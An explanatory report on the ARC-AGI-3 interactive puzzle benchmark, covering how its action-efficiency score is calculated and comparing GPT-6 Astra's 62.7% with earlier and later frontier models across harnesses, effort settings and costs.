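# GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score compared with earlier frontier models

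## What ARC-AGI-3 tests and how it is scored

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the announcement by ARC Prize, the foundation that built and runs the test. The previous best score was 30.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and OpenAI's own previous best was 7.8%. Models may have become much better at learning in unfamiliar surroundings, or part of the increase may come from how the test works. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the percentage measures.

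ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is the third test in a series. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) were static puzzles in which a model saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one into the other, and applied it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 also requires the model to act. ARC Prize wants the series to track how far AI remains from general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most of the scoring rules below follow from the efficiency requirement in that definition.

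### What a model sees and does

ARC Prize calls each game an *environment*. An environment has at least six levels, which the player takes in order, and the first is deliberately easy because it serves as a tutorial. At every turn the player receives a *frame*, a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 possible colours. People see the frame as a picture, while a model in ARC Prize's own set-up receives it as text, with 4,096 colour codes in rows, along with the current level number and a list of the actions the environment accepts.

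The full set of actions is five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell, and each environment uses some of these. Nothing on the board moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the list of available actions shows whether clicking is possible but not which cells respond, so blind trial and error can take many actions. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) counted four possible actions per turn in a preview environment with arrow keys and 4,096 in one with clicks. The preview environments were also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always had the same result, and the only sign of success was the end of a level.

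The model receives very few instructions. The prompt printed in the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then covers the format of the reply. The model is not told what counts as winning. It is also not told how ARC Prize will score its play, as OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

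The designers also tried to keep out anything a player could recognise from elsewhere. Environments contain no letters, digits, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". Players do need knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and collide, or that some things act on purpose. The designers considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

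Researchers disagree about whether a grid of numbers is a fair substitute for an image. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one environment in several forms. With the raw numbers, the model took 200 to 300 actions and never reached the goal. With an image of the same board, it needed 12 to 24. This was a single trial, so the size of the gap is unreliable. In the *ARC-AGI-3* technical report, ARC Prize argues that reading the grid cannot be what stops older models, because they solved some environments through the text interface once someone had supplied a good strategy.

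### One environment, from the first move

Banwait's trial used LS20, an environment that ARC Prize has published and anyone can play. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) re-ran recorded plays of LS20 on the game's own code. Some of the plays were by people at university workshops in Hanover, and others were by an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

A new player has four arrow keys and a board of coloured shapes. The first moves show which shape the player controls. Moves also drain a bar, and the player loses a life when it is empty. The lower left corner shows a figure that Aioanei and colleagues call the key. A goal elsewhere on the board has its own figure, and the player can enter only when the two figures match in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on a white plus on the floor rotates the key. On level 1, one rotation is enough to make the figures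 match. White frames then light up around the key and the goal, and the player walks into the goal to reach level 2.

The player has to connect a tile in one place with a change in a far corner, and nothing on the board explains the connection. In one play the model detected the flash, wrongly inferred that it had *collected* the plus, and still passed the level by moving to the goal. It corrected the error only some turns later. In 9 of the 18 human recordings that Aioanei and colleagues examined, the player turned the key again before going to the goal, which undid the match. The extra moves made the player less efficient on that level but let them see again what the plus does.

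Each later level adds to what the player already knows:

| Level | What is new | Human baseline, in actions | Share of the environment's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key, goal, turning tile, bar of moves | 22 | 3.6% |
| 2 | Tiles that refill the bar; moves cost twice as much; three turns needed | 123 | 7.1% |
| 3 | A tile that changes the key's colour; strips that throw the player to the next wall | 73 | 10.7% |
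| 4 | A tile that changes the key's shape | 84 | 14.3% |
| 5 | A changing tile that moves along a track | 96 | 17.9% |
| 6 | Two goals; all three kinds of changing tile move | 192 | 21.4% |
| 7 | Fog that hides everything beyond twenty cells | 186 | 25.0% |

ARC Prize names four abilities that this sort of play requires. *Exploration* is getting information by acting, such as stepping on the plus to see what happens. *Modelling* is using those observations to work out rules that predict the next frame. *Goal-setting* is deciding what to aim for without being told which shape is the goal. *Planning and execution* covers finding a route that turns the key the right number of times before the bar runs out, and changing the route when something unexpected happens. A player can show some of these abilities without the others. At the start of level 3, Qwen mentioned the new colour tile in all four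 of its plays, and in one called it a "color wheel", yet in three of the four it walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player went to the colour tile first. The score is calculated from action counts alone, so it doesn't measure the four abilities separately.

### From action counts to a percentage

ARC Prize calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). An action is any input that affects the state of the game. Thinking and tool calls do not count as actions.

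The calculation starts with a single level. Let *h* be the human baseline for that level, the number of actions against which ARC Prize compares the model, and let *a* be the number of actions the model took to complete it. The level score is the square of the ratio, with a ceiling:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A model that completes a level in as many actions as the human baseline gets 100% for that level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. A level that the model doesn't complete counts as zero. ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions because it considered 50% too generous for taking twice as many actions as the baseline. On the first level of LS20, where the baseline is 22 actions, the four Qwen plays took 21, 33, 40 and 46 actions, which works out to 110%, 44%, 30% and 23%.

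The ceiling keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from outweighing results on the others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current official rules, describes it loosely as "1.15x human baseline", but Banwait applies it after the squaring, as do Aioanei and colleagues. Under that interpretation, a model reaches the maximum once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer earns nothing more.

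Next come the weights. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on, since a player can sometimes get through an opening level by luck. (In the *ARC-AGI-3* technical report the chance of winning LS20's first level by random play is 1 in 355.) If an environment has *n* levels and the model completes the first *k*, its score for that environment is

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

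The first term in the brackets is a second ceiling, which limits the environment score to the weighted share of levels that the model completed. The final score is the unweighted average of E over all environments in the test set.

Take an imaginary environment with three levels, fewer than any real one has:

| Level | Baseline | Model's actions | Squared ratio | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
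| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 3 | 3.45 |

The points add up to 5.70 out of 6, so the model scores 95%. Its fast play on level 3 makes up for most of the points it lost by playing level 1 slowly. If it played levels 1 and 2 the same way but got stuck on level 3, it would keep 2.25 points and score 37.5%. Even flawless play on the first two levels would not raise its score above 50%, because they carry three of the six points.

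ARC Prize also stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions, because a full run of the test could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. The limit on level 1 of LS20 is 110 actions, so Banwait's run with the raw numbers would have ended there without scoring. The cut-off makes 4% the lowest possible score for a completed level, so the technical report's example of a model that scores 1% by taking 100 actions where a person takes 10 could not occur in an official run.

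ARC Prize changed the baseline and the ceiling on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level, and the ceiling on a level was 100%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best action count out of reach, and the baseline was so tight that this was enough to spoil a score. The old ceiling also meant that a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one would still score below 100%. (The example above would score 87.5% under the old ceiling.) ARC Prize put the net effect of the changes at half a percentage point. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol (the OpenAI model with 7.8%) and Astra all came after the changes, which therefore explain none of the difference between their scores.

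Models that solve different numbers of environments can get the same score. A model that finished every level of every environment with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score 62.7%, and so would a model that played 62.7% of the environments perfectly and completed no levels in the others. Because the formula squares efficiency, a model that finishes every level but uses more actions than the baseline can quadruple its score by halving its actions. ARC Prize observed that frontier models tend either to fail an environment or, once they understand it, to play at roughly human efficiency. If that is right, models lose most of their points on levels they never complete.

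### The people behind the baseline

The human figures come from a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, the separate write-up of the human study gives 458, and the Astra announcement gives about 500. ARC Prize doesn't reconcile these numbers, but the difference doesn't matter here. The participants were members of the public, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment solved. Participants had one attempt at each environment. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Most attempts were much shorter, and the median successful attempt took about eight minutes. Payment didn't depend on the number of actions used, so the testers had no more reason than the models to save actions.

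About ten people tried each environment. ARC Prize considered an environment for the benchmark only if at least two testers, working independently, completed every level. Otherwise it went back to its developer. Testers tried 414 candidate environments, and the finished benchmark has 135.

Astra's score uses the "upper-median" human as the baseline for each level. ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and picks the middle person, or the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even. If four people finish a level in 10, 12, 18 and 30 actions, the baseline is 18. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a different harness for these environments, gives the same definition. The scoring section of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* technical report still describes the baseline as the second-best human, which was the rule at launch, before the April change. A later section of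 the report gives the upper median, and the Astra announcement shortens this to the median among the players who completed the level.

People who failed a level therefore have no influence on its baseline. momom2, a LessWrong user, objected to this, calling the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had picked the measure that gave the result they wanted. The objection is partly fair as a criticism of that contrast, because a player who scores 100% matches the typical *successful* tester on every level, and the successful testers can be a small group by the later levels. It matters much less when comparing two models, since both face the same baselines.

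### How "humans solve 100%" fits with an average of 48%

When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical tester did. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 environments it has published, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the environment R11L finished it, while two of twelve finished SP80.

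OpenAI used the official gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. Its post doesn't show the calculation, and the company had an interest in a low figure because its own model was doing badly at the time, but the published results make the estimate believable. Thirteen people tried LS20. Six finished all seven levels, two completed five, one completed two, and the other four completed one at most. If all six finishers had earned full marks and everyone else the maximum for the levels they completed, the average would be only about 56%. The true figure must be lower, because some people who complete a level take more actions than the median, and the squared ratio lowers their scores. momom2 had estimated a range of 40 to 80% by reading values off ARC Prize's charts with help from Claude.

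Astra may well have beaten the average person, but comparing its 62.7% with this 48% doesn't establish that, because the two scores come from different environments. The logs that ARC Prize released cover only the published environments, which are easier for people as well as for models.

### Test sets, reasoning effort and harnesses

Those 25 published environments form the *Public set*, which has 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize built it as a demonstration and keeps Public scores off its official leaderboard because anyone can prepare a system for these environments. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the set by replaying human moves. The scores that open this section come from the *Semi-Private set*, 55 unpublished environments that are harder and rely on mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize calls it semi-private because testing a commercial model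 requires sending the frames to the company that runs it, which creates a small risk of a leak. ARC Prize keeps another 55 environments fully private for a prize competition.

A score can only be interpreted alongside the reasoning effort and harness used. *Reasoning effort* is a setting, from none to max, for how much a model thinks before it answers. Astra scored from 17.5% at low to 62.7% at max. The *harness* is the software that shows the model the frames, passes on its actions and controls what it remembers between turns. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once, it summarises the conversation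 instead of deleting the oldest part, which is called *compaction*. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

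## Scores under the Standard harness from March to December 2026

Between March and November 2026, the best Semi-Private score on the Standard harness rose from 0.37% to 81.2%, with all but about one percentage point of that rise coming after the beginning of June. Astra's 62.7% in September raised the record by more percentage points than any other result. The apparent size of Astra's gain depends on which earlier model it is compared with, and some of the earlier runs took place under different conditions.

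Most of the dates below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its running list of tested models. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date (2026) | Model | Company | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | – | 0.37% (also 0.2%) | $2,200 |
| March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | high | 0.26% | $5,200 |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | max | 0.25% (later 0.51%) | $8,900 |
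| March | Grok 4.20 | xAI | – | 0.00% | $3,800 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 0.43% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | – | 0.18% | – |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | – | 1.5% | just over $10,000 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | max | 7.8% | $25,100 |
| 16 July | Grok 4.5 | xAI | – | 0.32% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | high | 30.2% | $20,700 |
| 11 August | Grok 4.6 | xAI | – | 2.1% | – |
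| 2 September | **GPT-6 Astra** | OpenAI | max | **62.7%** | $26,098 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 4.6% | – |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | – | 52.7% | – |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 49.8% (incomplete) | – |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | xhigh | 81.2% | $21,900 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | low | 65.1% | – |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 70.3% | – |

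ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column without labeling the harness. Since September, most of the top scores on the list have come from the Provider Adapter harness, so Astra's 99.95% from that harness appears in the same column as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% from the Standard harness. Some later scores, such as 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.05% for Grok 4.7, could have come from either harness, so this report's table omits them.

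### Why the launch scores come in several versions

The March figures come from the launch coverage in The Decoder, an AI news site. For Opus 4.6, however, *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives 0.51%, about twice the launch figure, for a run with the same cost of $8,900. The most likely reason is the April switch from the second-best human to the median one as the baseline. ARC Prize could apply the new rule to old runs without replaying any games, because the model's action counts don't change. Because of the squaring, a baseline about 43% higher is enough to double a level's score. A gap of that size between the second-best and median players would not be surprising among ten members of the public.

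The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported scores is harder to explain. The leaderboard at the launch listed 0.2%, while The Decoder reported 0.37%. Rounding can't account for the difference, and the April change should have raised the score. The two figures may come from different runs or effort settings.

The launch models' scores are so close that passing one more tutorial level, perhaps by luck, could change their order. The set has 55 environments, so playing one perfectly adds 1.8 percentage points to the final score. In an environment with six levels, the opening level has one twenty-first of the weight, so completing it at human efficiency adds less than 0.1 percentage points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.18% for Opus 4.7, equivalent to about two such opening levels across the whole set. GPT-5.5's 0.43% is equivalent to about five.

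Opus 4.8 set a new record in June, but its score was still equivalent to less than one complete environment. Replying to ARC Prize's announcement thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a reader called Tre Smith asked about the margin of error and suggested treating any score below 10% as zero. That threshold is sensible for the spring models but a little too strict for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 7.8% is equivalent to about four complete environments. By the same conversion, Opus 5's score is equivalent to between 16 and 17 environments, and Astra's to between 34 and 35.

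Astra's score is about 170 times the best launch score, but that ratio is close to useless because the launch score comes from a few opening levels. The spring runs show that no model tested then could get far into these games on the Standard harness.

### Eight times or twice

The useful comparisons are with the two strongest models of July.

| Earlier model | Earlier score | Astra's score | Ratio | Difference in points |
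|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, both at max | 7.8% | 62.7% | 8.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high | 2.1% | 54.8% | 26 | 52.7 |
| Opus 5 at high, Astra at max | 30.2% | 62.7% | 2.1 | 32.5 |
| Opus 5, both at high | 30.2% | 54.8% | 1.8 | 24.6 |

The first row best shows OpenAI's own progress over eight weeks. It compares the company's best score before Astra with Astra's best, on the same harness, at the same effort setting and for almost the same money. At high effort, Astra scored 26 times as high as Sol, but the difference in points is slightly smaller than in the first row. The ratio is large only because Sol scored close to zero at that setting.

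Astra roughly doubled the previous record, which Opus 5 held. However, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed a run at high effort only, so Opus 5's score at max is unknown. Going from high to max added 5.7 points for Sol and 7.9 for Astra. If Opus 5 had gained about as much, it would have reached 36 to 38%, and Astra's lead at max would be about 25 points instead of 32.5. That is a guess based on two OpenAI models, but it is close to the 24.6-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 at high.

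Each company defines its own effort settings, so "high" may not mean the same amount of thinking at Anthropic as at OpenAI. The row that compares the two at high effort is still the fairest comparison available between the companies, because it avoids setting one model's best result against another's only result.

A fifth comparison, made in news reports, circulated more widely than any of these. It set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, a nearly thirteenfold increase. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Astra's figure comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Because the scores come from different harnesses, their ratio doesn't measure progress between the models.

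GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model than GPT-6 Astra, did not share Astra's advance. It scored 4.6%, a little below GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model that had set OpenAI's record. GPT-6.1 Sol, which ARC Prize lists 27 days after GPT-6 Sol, scored 52.7%, an increase of nearly 50 points.

### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize ran Astra at every effort setting, which it has done for few other models on this test. The last column shows each score as the equivalent number of complete environments, out of 55.

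| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost | Worth, in complete environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 34.5 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 32.6 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 30.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 21.2 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 9.6 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 19.4 |

Astra's score varies by 45 points depending on the effort setting. At low effort, it scored well below Opus 5 and only modestly above Sol. This is a good reason to be careful with every row of the main table that has a dash in the effort column.

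The scores rise in order from low to max, but "none" scores twice as high as "low". ARC Prize published the figures without explaining them. The reason may be how the Standard harness treats memory. A model that does no hidden thinking has to do its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. A model at low effort may do a little hidden thinking, lose it after every move, and write down less. If so, "none" changes how the model uses its notes and isn't simply the lowest effort setting.

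The costs are also surprising, since the best run was the cheapest of the six and the run with no reasoning was the most expensive, at almost twice the price. Reasoning costs money, but so does every move, because each move is a new request that includes the frames and notes so far. A model that understands a game early needs fewer moves to finish it. The low run was probably cheap despite its poor score because each level has a cut-off, so a model that gets stuck early also stops spending early. The medium run and the run with no reasoning would then have been expensive because they got further into the games but played inefficiently. ARC Prize hasn't confirmed this explanation, though it fits all six figures.

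If it is right, a larger budget can't explain Astra's high score at max, because Astra played worse when spending was higher.

### The prompt changed around June

Until about the end of May, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each game) only implied that notes in a model's reply would carry forward. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models missed this and replied with only a move, such as "ACTION1", which left no record of their reasoning for the next turn. Other companies' models explained their reasoning before naming a move.

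ARC Prize then rewrote the prompt to state explicitly that context carries forward and that the game executes the last action mentioned in a reply. The second clarification matters because a model that reasons in its reply can mention several moves before choosing one.

ARC Prize announced the new prompt with the Opus 4.8 result and said it would not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would cost about $40,000. For comparison, the six Standard runs of Astra three months later cost about $240,000 at list prices. The six models not retested are presumably the four launch models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The first six scores in the table therefore used the old prompt, and those from Opus 4.8 onward used the new one.

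Because of this, OpenAI's spring and summer scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, in effect without keeping notes. Its default runs contained so little visible reasoning that ARC Prize had to set up a separate mode to elicit explanations for its analysis of how the model played. It excluded those runs from the official score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% after being told explicitly that it could keep notes. Some of the difference may be due to the prompt, but no run separates the effect of the prompt from that of the change in model.

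It is uncertain how much the old prompt lowered GPT-5.5's score, but the Claude results hint that it wasn't the only reason the score was low. The Claude models did think aloud under the old prompt and scored no better, with 0.51% for Opus 4.6 after rescoring and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, so being willing to write notes was clearly not enough to score well in spring 2026. Because the Claude models thought aloud even under the old prompt, Anthropic's scores are the cleaner record of the first half of the year. They rose from 0.18% for Opus 4.7 to 1.5% for Opus 4.8, and then to 30.2% for Opus 5 less than eight weeks later. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 runs both used the new prompt.

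Astra, Sol and Opus 5 all played under the new wording, so the change does not affect the factor of eight or the factor of two.

### The $10,000 limit

The early and late runs also differed in cost. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it limited each run to $10,000. Astra's best run cost two and a half times that, so earlier models might have failed partly because ARC Prize cut their runs short.

The costs in the table don't support the suspicion. All four launch models scored badly without reaching the limit, and the most expensive cost $8,900 to test. The estimate of $40,000 for retesting six models averages under $7,000 each, which suggests that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored badly without reaching it. Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit, but ARC Prize seems to have noticed only afterwards, since it reported the overrun and promised a fixed maximum per game in future.

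By July the cost limit no longer applied in practice, though it had not been formally dropped. Lehmann and colleagues put the cost of the Sol run at $25,100 and the Opus 5 run at $20,700, or $456 and $376 for each of the 55 environments. Astra at max cost $475 per environment, and the old limit would have allowed $182. Astra at max therefore had almost no spending advantage over Sol and a modest one over Opus 5. At high effort, Astra's run cost nearly twice as much as Opus 5's. These figures use retail token prices, which partly reflect what each company chooses to charge.

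ARC Prize's written rules are out of date, and the record of actual runs is a better guide on the following points. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* still has the $10,000 cap and states that no Semi-Private run can exceed it. The notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still state that it will show only systems that cost less than $10,000, although every Astra run cost more. The policy also describes the Public set as harder than the Semi-Private set, but ARC Prize says the opposite elsewhere, and Opus 4.8 scored higher on the Public set (4.9%) than on the Semi-Private set (1.5%).

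ARC Prize's policy for all the rows is to give models no code execution or web search by default, and it says it will disclose any exception. Astra didn't get its 62.7% by writing programs to search for solutions.

### How much could be luck

ARC Prize runs each model once per setting, so the scores have no error bars. One can still calculate an upper limit on how much luck affected them.

Luck does the most damage if every environment is all or nothing, with the same chance of success in each. If *p* is the score as a fraction, the standard deviation of the final score from run to run is then

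√( p(1 − p) / 55 )

This gives 6.5 percentage points for Astra at max and 6.2 for Opus 5. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard deviation of 9.0 points for the difference between the two scores. The true figure is probably much smaller, because a given model always solves some environments and always fails others, and neither kind adds variation. The calculation assumes that luck in one game is independent of luck in the next.

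Astra's lead of 32.5 points over Opus 5 is 3.6 times this upper limit, and its lead of 24.6 points at equal effort is 2.7 times the limit. Both leads are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Astra and Sol is so wide that chance hardly needs considering.

The 3.4-point difference between Astra at max and at xhigh could easily be chance, and so could the 3.2 points by which GPT-6 Sol fell short of GPT-5.6 Sol. The odd 17.7-point gap between "none" and "low" is a little over twice the upper limit, so it is probably real, but a second run at each setting would be worthwhile before anyone bases a theory on it.

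### The Fable scores that don't exist

Anthropic sells two lines of large models, Opus and Fable, and for most of 2026 only the Opus line had scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with scores for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but none for ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, also has scores for only the first two tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a well-known blog on language models, noted the missing Fable 5 score when Astra came out, because he regarded Fable as the model Astra was meant to compete with.

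This matters because "the previous best" means the best that ARC Prize had tested. Press coverage quoted ARC Prize as putting Fable-class models near 20%. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5, but the article's measured comparison is with Sol, whose record Opus 5 nearly quadrupled. If the 20% remark is accurate and covers Fable 5, the best model available in June was already well above the 7.8% that became the official record a month later. The rise to Opus 5's score in July would then be about ten points, much less abrupt than it looks in the table.

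This problem affects Astra's margin less. A Fable 5 score near 20% would be below Opus 5's and would not change the margin. Fable 5.1, which ARC Prize lists one day before Astra, could have changed it. A score above 30.2% for that model would have narrowed the margin, but the amount is unknown without a run.

Results from other set-ups can't replace the missing data, because a high score on the Public set with another harness predicts very little about a model's score on the Semi-Private set with the Standard harness. Lehmann and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 94.6% on the Public set with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model use code to search a complete log of its play. But they got 100% on the Public set with their own harness, Tycho, from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which are 22 points apart on the Semi-Private set with the Standard harness.

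### After Astra

Astra held the record for about two months. On 4 December, ARC Prize released Standard harness results of 81.2% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the same results as 81.17% and 70.31%, along with the effort settings.

Luo and colleagues note that the higher score, Fable 5.2's, came from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training was finished, so the model tested was slightly different from the one Anthropic released. Its 18.5-point lead over Astra is a little more than twice the upper limit for luck and is probably real. Its 10.9-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is too small to be sure of from one run each, as is GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6-point improvement over Astra with both models at max.

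Google's two results are the hardest to compare with Astra's. Gemini 4 Argon's 49.8% comes from incomplete runs. When a model doesn't produce full output, ARC Prize counts the remaining tasks as failures, according to its leaderboard notes. Argon's score is therefore a minimum, and it may rank below Astra only because of the missing games. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Luo and colleagues report 65.1% at low effort and omit the high-effort run because it covered only 30 of the 55 environments. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, but the costs and token counts needed to check whether "low" means the same thing at both companies are missing. Carbon at the setting Google labels low did about as well as Astra at OpenAI's highest setting.

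## The view that Astra learns unfamiliar environments far better than its predecessors

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as an advance in learning. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". He said that Astra is better at solving new environments and learns them more efficiently. ARC Prize used nearly the same phrase in its own announcement and supported it with extracts from recorded play. The recordings matter because a score can't show whether a model understood a game or completed it some other way.

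### How far the claims go

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI (artificial general intelligence). When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark (scoring close to 100%) would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning in September. The Next Web quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, brought forward his forecast for AGI. He said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on reporting by The Decoder. The article doesn't give his old or new forecast date.

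The phrase "twice as fast" may come from an older prediction by Chollet. Under a comment by intenex on Hacker News, the user z7 quoted a February post in which Chollet expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter about seven months after that post and five months after the benchmark's launch. No model has saturated the test on the Standard harness, so whether Chollet's forecast was too slow depends on the harness. He had also written that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted the benchmark directly, so a model that beats his forecast has not necessarily become better at learning in general.

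Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the strongest claim. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Gizmodo, citing Wired, quotes him as saying "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Brockman named no definition, test or threshold. According to Fortune (2026), he linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, meaning a model that operates a computer as a person does. His claim covers far more than puzzle games, so no result on ARC-AGI-3 could settle it. We can use the recordings to test at least part of Kamradt's narrower claim.

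### What went wrong in the spring

The evidence on the earlier models comes from ARC Prize's May 2026 study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize collected 160 recorded plays of the Public set by the two models, about three per model for each game, along with the models' written reasoning. It wrote a correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the reasoning with that strategy. It then looked for errors that recurred across games and in both models, and a person checked the findings.

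The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called CD82, the player has to copy a picture in the top left corner using a bucket of paint. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. But it never combined the two by turning the bucket the right way and then dipping it, and it scored zero.

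Both models also mistook new games for old ones, and their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. GPT-5.5 thought LS20, the game with the key and the turning tile, was Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's suggestion that the object in the middle "might be the ball". LS20 has no ball, and the model wasted its moves trying to play Breakout.

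The remaining error was to win a level with a mistaken theory of the game and then rely on that theory in the next level. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Passing the first level still earned it 2.04% for the environment, so a low score can include levels that a model passed without understanding them.

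Kamradt said the models differed in *compression*, by which he meant reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all. In AR25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on anything.

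These examples help explain the spring scores, but ARC Prize didn't report how often each error occurred, so the size of the later decline in errors is unknown. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from the separate analysis mode, not from its scored runs.

Lost reasoning could also explain some of the errors. A model that no longer has its earlier reasoning can look exactly like one that fails to connect two observations. After reading the study, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and at first saw similarly poor play, but then found that changing two settings tripled the model's score. This explanation fits Opus 4.7's mistake in CD82 less well, because Claude models wrote their thoughts in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

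### Rules and equations in June and July

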